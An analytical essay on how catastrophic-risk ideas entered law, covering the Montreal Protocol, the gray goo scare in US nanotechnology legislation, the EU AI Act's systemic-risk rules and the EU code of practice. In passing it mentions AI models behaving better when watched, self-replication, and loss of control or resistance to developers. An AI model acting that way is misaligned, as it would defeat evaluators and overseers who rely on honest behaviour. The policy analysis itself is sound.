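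Methyl bromide offers a rough test of Falkner's argument. Strawberry growers used this ozone-depleting pesticide to fumigate soil, and they had no replacement they liked as well. In 2003, according to E-International Relations, the United States warned that its leadership role in the treaty was at risk unless other countries accommodated it on methyl bromide. The treaty was the same and the science was of the same kind, but the American position was very different. That supports Falkner, although the change of administration may also explain the difference.

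The result was partly luck. A committee of the past, present and future chairs of the European Community's environment ministers drafted the Community's negotiating position. When Britain, which resisted strict controls, rotated off the committee, it could support tougher ones. The threat of American legislation may also have helped. At a hearing in May 1987, Senator John Chafee, who had introduced bills on CFCs, asked Benedick whether they had strengthened the American negotiating position. Benedick said yes, but this is weak evidence because it would have been awkward to tell the senator otherwise.

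### Machines that copy themselves

The nanotechnology warning began with *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler described hypothetical "assemblers", devices that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. The physicist Freeman Dyson had speculated about self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, but Drexler spelled out how they might go wrong. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). People came to call this outcome "gray goo".

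The nanotechnology warning reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of intelligent nanorobots, followed in 2002. The staff briefing for *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, a hearing the House Committee on Science held in April 2003, cited both the essay and the novel. One of the four witnesses was Christine Peterson, a co-author of Drexler's and president of the Foresight Institute, which promoted his ideas. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said that gray goo was "not a fear I share" and worried more about how the idea would affect the debate.

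Boehlert was also the main sponsor of a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The version the committee approved in May, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", the usual name for Drexler's programme. The study was to identify the barriers to it, seek a consensus on whether it was feasible and, if so, estimate when it might reach commercial scale. A separate study would consider whether self-replicating machines and their release into nature needed safety standards. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

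The final *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) replaced the study of molecular manufacturing with a one-time study "to determine the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly". Self-assembly is a different process from the one Drexler proposed, in which machines would put each molecule in its place. Molecules self-assemble when they settle into a pattern without help, as water does when it freezes into crystals, and chemists already knew that this worked.

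People on both sides said the switch was deliberate. *TNT Weekly* (2003), an industry newsletter, first attributed it to a politician's confusion, but withdrew that explanation after hearing from better-placed people. According to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that had backed the bill, said that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". An earlier draft and matching accounts from both sides are good evidence that somebody deliberately cut Drexler's programme. The evidence about who cut it is weaker, because Modzelewski had a motive to advertise the alliance's influence.

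The drafters kept the safety study, so Congress asked for advice on self-replicating machines but declined to ask whether anyone could build them. *TNT Weekly* found this absurd. The decision makes more sense politically, since a study of standards committed nobody to anything, whereas a feasibility study might have given Drexler's programme a claim on federal money.

The Act also contains an early trace of the fears about AI. Semiconductor Digest reported in *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) that Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, added a reference to "nonhuman intelligence" at the committee stage. In the Act, this became a duty to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the societal concerns that nanotechnology raised. Sherman also wanted to reserve 5 per cent of the research budget for such concerns, but the committee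 voted that down.

### How the scenario faded

*A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council study that Congress had ordered, found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices but not sufficient on its own for complicated ones, because the process cannot correct mistakes. If each join has a probability *p* of going wrong, an object with *n* joins comes out perfect with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one join in 10,000 goes wrong on average, an object with 10,000 joins comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with 100,000 joins about once in 22,000 attempts.

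The committee then took up Drexler's programme anyway. It accepted that the theoretical arguments used established science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps, and it concluded that the eventual capabilities of such systems could not be "predicted with confidence". It recommended funding experiments rather than dismissing the programme, and the Foresight Institute welcomed that call.

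The committee's chapter on responsible development covers the safety of particles that companies were already making. It cites experiments in which carbon nanotubes had toxic effects in the lungs of mice and rats, and the National Research Council recommended more research of this kind. The chapter does not discuss self-replicating machines, although they were first on the list that Congress had sent.

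In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had taken the same approach in their 2004 report *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*. They discussed self-replicating machines in an annex and had seen no evidence that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future. Their main safety proposals concerned the toxicity of nanoparticles.

By then Drexler had retreated too. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. It could work like a factory, with each machine fixed in place and doing one job. The Foresight Institute said a machine taken out of such a system would be as inert "as a light bulb pulled from its socket". A runaway replicator would need five capabilities in one tiny package, including mobility, and manufacturers would have little reason to combine them. Drexler and Phoenix still wanted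 a ban on anything of the kind, but considered new weapons the more serious danger. The technical argument is good, but Drexler also had a practical reason to make it, because grey goo had become an embarrassment to a programme that was looking for funds.

### What the two cases suggest for AI

The 1978 aerosol ban shows that governments will act on a calculation when acting is cheap. The expensive cuts came after Farman had measured a loss of ozone. With runaway replicators, there was nothing to measure, and attention drifted to nanoparticles, which toxicologists could test in rats. AI falls between the ozone and replicator cases. Developers can test whether a model helps with a pathogen or a computer break-in, while much of the evidence on loss of control is less direct, so we would expect legal texts to be more definite about misuse. But dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a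 model could do, whereas Farman measured the damage itself. An AI model may also behave better when it is being watched, a problem that ozone measurements don't have.

The ozone treaty did not require complete agreement among experts. In 1987 atmospheric scientists broadly accepted the mechanism but still disputed the size and timing of the harm. Drexler had far less support. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said that assemblers could not work, and most researchers in the field thought it too early to predict what such systems might do. Turing laureates support the AI warnings, but the profession is divided, which points to laws that both camps can tolerate, such as duties to test and disclose. An important difference from nanotechnology is that the leading AI companies are trying to build the systems that the warnings describe, whereas most nanotechnologists were making particles,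 coatings and electronics and could abandon Drexler's assemblers without giving up any of their own work.

The aerosol ban suggests that legislators will start with the requirements that are easiest to meet. For AI, this would mean requiring written safety plans and reports, which cost little compared with training a frontier model, long before limiting what developers may build. Such a start can achieve little, as CFC production recovered within six years of the ban. Refrigerators still work with a different coolant, but there may be no similar substitute for a model whose knowledge of biology is useful for both vaccines and weapons.

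Industry's position mattered in both cases, and it was not simply hostile to government in either. DuPont came to accept rules that would also bind its competitors. Nanotechnology companies wanted public money, and Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for the field between 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The companies therefore had good reason to keep fears of gray goo from threatening that funding. AI companies have both kinds of motive, and some of their leaders signed the extinction statement themselves. They would probably support rules that resemble their existing practice and bind their rivals, and oppose rules that restrict what they can build. Their support for a law would then be poor evidence that experts had persuaded them, because commercial interest could also explain it, as historians still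 debate in DuPont's case.

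## The EU AI Act: how systemic risk entered the text

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 required little of companies that built large general-purpose models. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sifting job applications, and leave most others alone. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of applications to count as high-risk. Suppliers of pre-trained models appeared only in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, which said they should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies building on their work.

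The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, extra duties for those with "systemic risk", and a recital that mentions biological weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves. Negotiators wrote the rules on systemic risk in the autumn of 2023, at the end of the process.

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and the country holding it writes the Council's drafts. Once both bodies have a position, a few negotiators from each settle the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

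### Three presidencies

Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, wanted to leave general-purpose systems out of the Act. The Act attached its duties to a system's "intended purpose", and Slovenia's drafters reasoned that software which can translate, recognise images or answer questions has no purpose in that sense. Their new Article 52a, described in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), would apply the law to such software only when somebody used it in a high-risk application.

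France reversed this six months later. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French draft deleted Article 52a and gave some duties to the makers of general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems". The stated reason, which had nothing to do with catastrophe, was to share responsibility fairly. A company that builds a hiring tool on a supplier's model cannot easily check how the supplier trained it, so the supplier should do part of the work.

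The Czech presidency brought the governments to a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The governments kept the French idea but left the details to an implementing act, a secondary rule that the Commission would write later. Kutterer points out that a supplier could also avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

American technology companies had campaigned hard against even this much. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, argues in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that the campaign got both the Council and the Parliament to postpone the question. The governments' own disagreements, which Kutterer describes, would also explain the delay.

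The Council had already been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not put the subject on the agenda. This fits John Kingdon's account, in which a shock helps proposals that already exist. The later rules on systemic risk fit his account less well, because they were not among the proposals of 2022.

### Parliament turns to the models

The Parliament was slower than the Council and was still writing its position when ChatGPT became famous. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, steered the bill. In March 2023 they proposed classifying as high-risk any system that could produce complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

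Lobbyists objected too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 67 meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of the Parliament that month, the most of any month in the year. Over the following weeks the Parliament moved to a narrower plan, which it adopted on 14 June as Article 28b. The article covered "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers had coined for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their makers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and involve independent experts in doing so.

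The pause letter and the extinction statement had come out that spring, but the list of risks in Article 28b did not include loss of control or weapons. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office and followed the talks closely, described the Parliament's aim in much the same terms as the French had. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that Zenner wrote of a "holistic value chain" approach that would catch problems such as language bias early, whatever the model was later used for.

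Groups worried about catastrophe were active in Brussels by then. For the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute recommended a single category of general-purpose AI covering foundation models and generative systems, and the final Act has one. This is weak evidence of influence, since the Council had used the term since 2021 and merging its category with Parliament's was an obvious compromise. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, argued in a report that developers were acting irresponsibly by warning regulators of great dangers while racing to build more dangerous models. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose own complaints were mostly about discrimination, copyright and monopoly, quoted this passage against the companies. People who feared catastrophe and critics of corporate power agreed at least that the models themselves should be regulated.

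In her State of the Union speech in September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement, but the Act does not mention extinction. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, welcomed the omission and concluded that "alarmism" had not swayed the regulators. It came out in January, before the full text was public, and the recitals complicate that conclusion.

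### A tier for "very capable" models

Spain held the Council presidency during the decisive months. Two of its notes to the other governments, dated 17 October and 28 November, record how the rules took shape. Both are titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023).

The October note proposed a special tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which people might not yet fully understand. Their makers would have to assess and reduce risks, including "possible systemic risks", and let outside experts attack the models to find weaknesses. A new AI Office would vet these experts and could, as a last resort, suspend a model.

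Much of this came from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law gives every platform some basic duties and puts heavier ones on the largest, which must assess the "systemic risks" of their services. The Spanish note used the same tiered structure. It modelled the vetted testers on the platform law's "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. It also proposed another tier for widely used systems, starting at 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. The platform law's heaviest duties also begin at 45 million users.

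The platform law offered no way to tell which models were "very capable", so the note used training compute. According to the note, nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure capabilities, but "researchers have identified proxies", such as the number of operations in training. The drafters suggested a threshold matching the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. A developer whose model exceeded it could try to show that the model did not belong in the tier, and the AI Office could add a model that fell below it. The mechanisms in the final Act are close to these.

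Google criticized the compute threshold in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper from the same month. Google argued that two models trained with equal compute could differ greatly in safety if one company had tested and corrected its model and the other had not. It also pointed out, as Anderljung and colleagues had, that better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. Google compared tests of a model's performance to crash tests for cars, and thought them a better guide than details of how the model was produced.

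The technical points were sound, but Google also conceded that such tests were "not commonly established or defined" and wanted to leave their definition to voluntary codes. Until the tests were agreed, a law based on them would not have applied to any particular model. Google also opposed compulsory testing by outsiders.

### The revolt of November

In November France and Germany rejected the tiers, and Italy joined them. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report carried in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under their proposal, developers would publish a description of each model, including its intended uses and the results of studies on bias, and would face no sanctions at first.

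*AI Act at risk* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes the change to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies. France had put its hopes in Mistral, a start-up founded that spring. Cédric O, a founding adviser to Mistral and former French digital minister, wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter from 150 European companies against the Parliament's plan.

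The governments' wording resembled the industry's. According to TechInformed, the three governments wrote in their joint paper that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Microsoft had asked the Commission in March to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. This does not prove that the governments copied Microsoft, because the Commission's 2021 proposal rested on the same principle and all three had supported it. Still, France's support for the change is hard to explain by principle alone. In May 2022, before France had Mistral to protect, its own presidency had brought general-purpose systems into the Act.

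The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The Council's draft of 28 November no longer included the vetted outside testers. Makers of the most capable models would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and help the Commission draw up codes of practice. The draft's two tests for systemic risk were a threshold of 10^26 operations and a reach of 10,000 business users. It defined systemic risk in terms that would suit a banking regulation, as the potential for "serious negative impact on products, capital and services and the society as a whole".

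Eight days later the text was very different. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, lowers the threshold tenfold, to 10^25. It requires adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The definition of systemic risk now mentions public safety and fundamental rights, and a long new recital lists particular dangers. According to a line at the top, bold type marks changes to a "Commission compromise proposal", so Commission officials probably did much of the drafting. Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks.

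### What the Act requires

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha records in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on the models. The draft of 6 December had "and" instead of "or" between reach and harm, so a dangerous model with few users might have fallen outside the definition.

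High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, technical tests and benchmarks can show that a model has these capabilities or something equivalent, or the Commission can decide that it does, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Because few accepted tests existed, the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

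When a developer passes the threshold, or learns that it will, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. For models that the Commission designates itself, Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, which are the internal values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
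- the compute used in training, or related figures such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be large at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

The 10,000 business users, which in November would have been a test in their own right, survive here as one consideration among several.

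Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay; and keep the model and its hardware secure. Developers who publish their models openly are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary documentation duties unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

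A developer can work out where it stands with a short calculation. For the usual kind of language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text on which the model trains. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

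6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

This is nearly four times the Act's threshold but well under half of the 10^26 in the November draft. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would come to about 6.6 × 10^24, which is below both.

### Where the number came from

It is fairly clear that AI governance researchers supplied the general idea of a compute threshold. Kutterer credits the "Center for AI Governance", presumably the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Anderljung worked at that centre, so the two credits probably lead back to the same people. The Spanish note of October separately attributed the idea to researchers, without naming any. The timing and wording also support this claim.

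The source of the 10^26 figure in the November draft is less certain. The figure matches both the example in Anderljung and colleagues' paper and the threshold in an executive order President Biden signed on 30 October, so a drafter in Brussels could have taken it from either.

No public record shows who proposed 10^25, the threshold that became law, or why. Kutterer reports only that negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26. The published drafts show that the number fell between 28 November and 6 December but give no reason. One likely explanation is that the earlier, higher threshold would have covered no models. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, then the best-known model, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is between the two thresholds. Members of the Parliament who had spent a year promising to regulate the technology behind ChatGPT could hardly have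 accepted a rule that left it out. If so, the negotiators had a political reason for setting a stricter threshold than the researchers' example.

### The words of Recital 110

Recital 110 explains what the legislators meant by systemic risk. The text in the European Commission's *Recital 110* is almost the same as the draft of 6 December. The recital combines two vocabularies, and most of its phrases closely resemble wording in earlier documents.

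| Words or ideas in Recital 110 | Closest earlier text | Field of origin |
|---|---|---|
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023: the same words | AI safety research |
| Models that make copies of themselves, "self-replicate" or train other models | G7 code of conduct, October 2023: nearly the same words | AI safety research |
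| Lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities | G7 code: nearly the same words | AI safety research and national security |
| A chain reaction that could affect "an entire city" | G7 code: the same words | Unclear |
| Harmful bias and discrimination; threats to democratic values and human rights | G7 code: nearly the same words | Human rights |
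| Foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes | Digital Services Act: similar words | Platform law |
| "dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" | Digital Services Act: similar words | Platform law |

The recital attributes its list of particular dangers to "international approaches" without naming them. The matches identify them as the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 countries' code for AI developers. The declaration came out of a summit that the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the G7 countries had published their code two days before the summit began. The EU took part in both. The draft of 6 December contains the broken phrase "international approaches such have so far identified", which looks like the remains of a "such as" followed by examples that somebody deleted.

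AI safety researchers may therefore have influenced this part of the Act without lobbying anyone in Brussels. The G7's list expands one that leading AI companies had accepted at the White House in July 2023, which already mentioned models that "self-replicate". Two months before that, Shevlane and colleagues, several of whom worked at those companies, had listed "self-proliferation" as a dangerous capability. The wording can be traced from the White House to the G7 and then to Brussels. The earlier step, from the researchers to the White House list, is only probable, since the researchers used a different word and the companies could have taken the idea from elsewhere in the field.

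This route would also explain how researchers' fears reached the text even though senior Commission officials met mostly with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory found that of the 97 meetings on AI these officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. But the Commission had already agreed to the phrases abroad, and France, Germany and Italy could not easily object to them. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, the three governments wanted their own code of conduct to follow the G7's principles.

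The researchers had explained why a capable system might resist its developers and had quantified the harm they feared. Recital 110 includes neither the explanation nor the numbers, and its phrase "issues of control" could describe anything from a takeover to a chatbot that ignores instructions. Recitals also do not create duties. In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) complains that the Act borrows the vocabulary of AI safety but "stops short of engaging" with alignment or control. This is wrong if taken literally, since the recital names both, but it fairly describes the articles, none of which specifies what a developer should do about a model that escapes control.

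### What the companies won

The companies spent heavily to influence the Act. The technology sector's lobbying budgets in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google alone had ten meetings on AI with commissioners or their staff in 2023, almost as many as all civil society groups together. Sam Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that copied the layout of the negotiators' working document, with a column for "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text would go.

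In November 2023, at the low point of the negotiations, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models. The final text is more mixed. The companies succeeded most clearly in limiting outside scrutiny. Microsoft had asked governments to remove references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The Parliament's article had required independent experts and the Spanish note had given them a large role, but Article 55 lets a developer do the testing itself. Microsoft had also wanted to exempt models that were not on the market, and the Act excludes those used only for research and development before release.

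They lost on other points. Google failed to remove the compute threshold, which became stricter. The duty to publish a summary of training data stayed, although the companies called it "unnecessary" or "burdensome". The three governments had wanted codes instead of legal duties, but the Act uses codes as one way of meeting legal duties. It is impossible to tell from meeting counts which of these results lobbying caused. The removal of the independent experts is the best candidate, because several companies asked for it in writing, and the experts were still in a draft from October but are not in the final articles.

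The pattern is close to what Paul Sabatier's theory of coalitions predicts. The side that wanted rules for the models kept its main principle but conceded on who would check compliance. Peter Haas's theory fits less well because AI experts were publicly divided in 2023. Officials mainly took a way of measuring models from researchers, and people could accept that measure whether or not they believed humans might lose control of AI.

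### A legal name for not knowing

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turned the scientific uncertainty about these models into a legal category without resolving it. In finance, "systemic risk" has a fairly definite meaning, the risk that one institution's failure will bring down others that depend on it. The AI Act stretches the term to cover weapons, accidents, discrimination and damage to democracy, which have little in common except that they might be large. Carey thinks the term mostly reflects the fact that nobody knows what the models will do.

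The definition looks circular, because a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, regardless of how dangerous those are. The definition and the fixed threshold in Article 51 will also cover increasingly different sets of models, since last year's best model stops meeting the definition when a better one appears, while more models pass the threshold every year as computing gets cheaper. Carey cites a count of about 25 models above the 10^25 threshold in 2025, and they cannot all have matched the most advanced.

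Carey compares the Act to EU fishing rules that set the size of the mesh in nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the reasoning, because removing the largest fish also removed the stock most likely to produce large offspring. Carey takes this as a warning about writing unsettled science into law. (The article also contains slips, such as a threshold of a million end users that Annex XIII does not have, but they do not affect the argument.)

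Defenders of the Act can argue that a law needs a way to update its numbers. The Commission can amend the threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, without reopening the whole law, and can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that flexibility may have been the deciding factor when legislators defined general-purpose systems. Legislators had reason to want it, since ChatGPT had made the original proposal outdated in less than two years. A precise list of dangers written in 2021 would probably have omitted most of those in Recital 110.

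This reply works for which models the law covers, because the compute threshold is predictable, even if it is a crude measure of danger. It is much weaker on what developers must do. The Montreal Protocol was also adopted before the science was settled, but it specified the chemicals and the size of the cuts, so producers could tell whether they had complied. Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how much risk is too much.

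Carey's strongest point is that developers can help fill this gap. The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, and Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite them to help draft it. They know the models best, but they also have the most to gain from a narrow reading of the risks.

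## The EU code of practice: who decided what systemic risk means

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it gives no method and no list of risks. The EU often regulates products this way. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as product-safety legislation, which sets requirements and leaves the operational rules to European standards bodies. Those bodies had no standards ready for general-purpose models, and the duties would apply from August 2025. Article 56 therefore provided for a code of practice that developers could follow until the standards were ready.

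The code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that refuses must show this another way. If the code was late or inadequate, the Commission could impose "common rules" of its own, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

### Thirteen drafters

The European Commission's AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including no financial interests), and gender and geographic balance. The thirteen led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies.

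Some of the chairs and vice-chairs had helped to create the ideas they were now turning into rules. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, had signed both public appeals of 2023. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair for governance, was the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which less than two years earlier had called for a process to set safety standards for frontier models. Among the others, Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, was a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, and Alexander Peukert, a co-chair for transparency and copyright, was a law professor in Frankfurt.

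Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the code's plenary, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. After the third draft, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

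The drafts explain in a few places what the comments changed. The first draft would have required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Respondents warned that company lawyers might then make staff seek approval before researching dangers at all, and the chairs dropped the requirement.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second in December and the third on 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late. The number of commitments for developers of models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, partly because the chairs merged some.

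### From six risks to four

Every version of the code named the main systemic risks, and from the second draft onwards signatories had to examine each one. The first draft named six, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
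|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
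| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory, if illegal | Optional | An example to consider |

In the second draft, the chairs explained how they had chosen the systemic risks. Besides the Act's own definition, they had considered whether a harm could spread quickly, set off further harms, be hard to reverse, or result from the actions of a few people. They had also considered whether major international documents recognised the risk and whether a developer could measure it. A pathogen or a cyberattack fits the first group of criteria much better than discrimination does, since biased decisions usually accumulate slowly, but the chairs still required developers to assess the risk of discrimination.

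Three months later they moved it to a list of optional risks, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and the environment, as Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* reports.

The final text requires signatories to examine the four specified risks in every case. They must also list other possible risks, using examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power. They then decide which of these are systemic. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A developer that concludes its model's biases are no different from those of older models does not have to examine them further.

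In the final list of capabilities that may create systemic risk, the chairs restored those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which the second draft's list had lacked. But a developer has to consider these capabilities only as a possible source of risk.

### The dispute over discrimination

The chairs argued that other parts of the Act, and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt with the optional risks better. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, checked this claim law by law in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The Act's rules on bias apply only to high-risk applications, so they don't cover models used for anything else. A company that builds a hiring tool can do little about a fault in the underlying model. France had used a similar argument in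 2022 to bring general-purpose models into the Act. The platform law requires only the largest services to assess risks, and the digital markets law does not require companies to assess risks to rights.

CDT also disputed the chairs' reading of "specific to the high-impact capabilities". A model used in thousands of products can spread an ordinary fault widely, and Recital 110 lists bias and discrimination among the risks. CDT cited research in which larger models handled African-American English better but showed more bias against its speakers. That is a good reply to the claim that bias is unrelated to capability, although a finding about one dialect cannot settle whether the two are related in general.

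The chairs' reading is legally defensible, because the definition is in an article and the examples are only in a recital. But the Act did not require the change, since the same definition was already in force when the chairs made discrimination a compulsory risk category.

Pressure from companies may have influenced the new list. According to Slaughter and May, several large developers had said they would not sign the earlier version, and a voluntary code without them would have achieved little. CDT (2025) and other groups responded in a joint letter to the argument that the new list made compliance easy because many companies already used similar frameworks. They said that only one of the company frameworks cited in support of the draft seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse content. This evidence is circumstantial, and the companies did not get everything they wanted.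 CDT praised the third draft for strengthening outside assessment.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, blame the Act, which on their argument gave the chairs a poor definition that they applied faithfully. They argue that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of single models and neglects the connections between institutions that matter in finance. If many employers and lenders rely on the same biased model, its errors spread through all of them, whether or not it is the most advanced model available.

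### Why loss of control stayed

Critics with very different interests attacked the most speculative item on the list. CDT (2024) complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to rights for which there was evidence. Commenting on the third draft in its *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, wrote that loss of control was closer to "a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It added that there was no scientific consensus on how to test for loss of control, and that this would hurt small developers most. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected more generally that some provisions were too complex or went beyond the Act.

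The chairs kept loss of control as a systemic risk and responded to objections by citing the precautionary principle, which the final text applies to risks that science cannot yet fully assess. In a closing statement, they responded to concerns about small developers by saying they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

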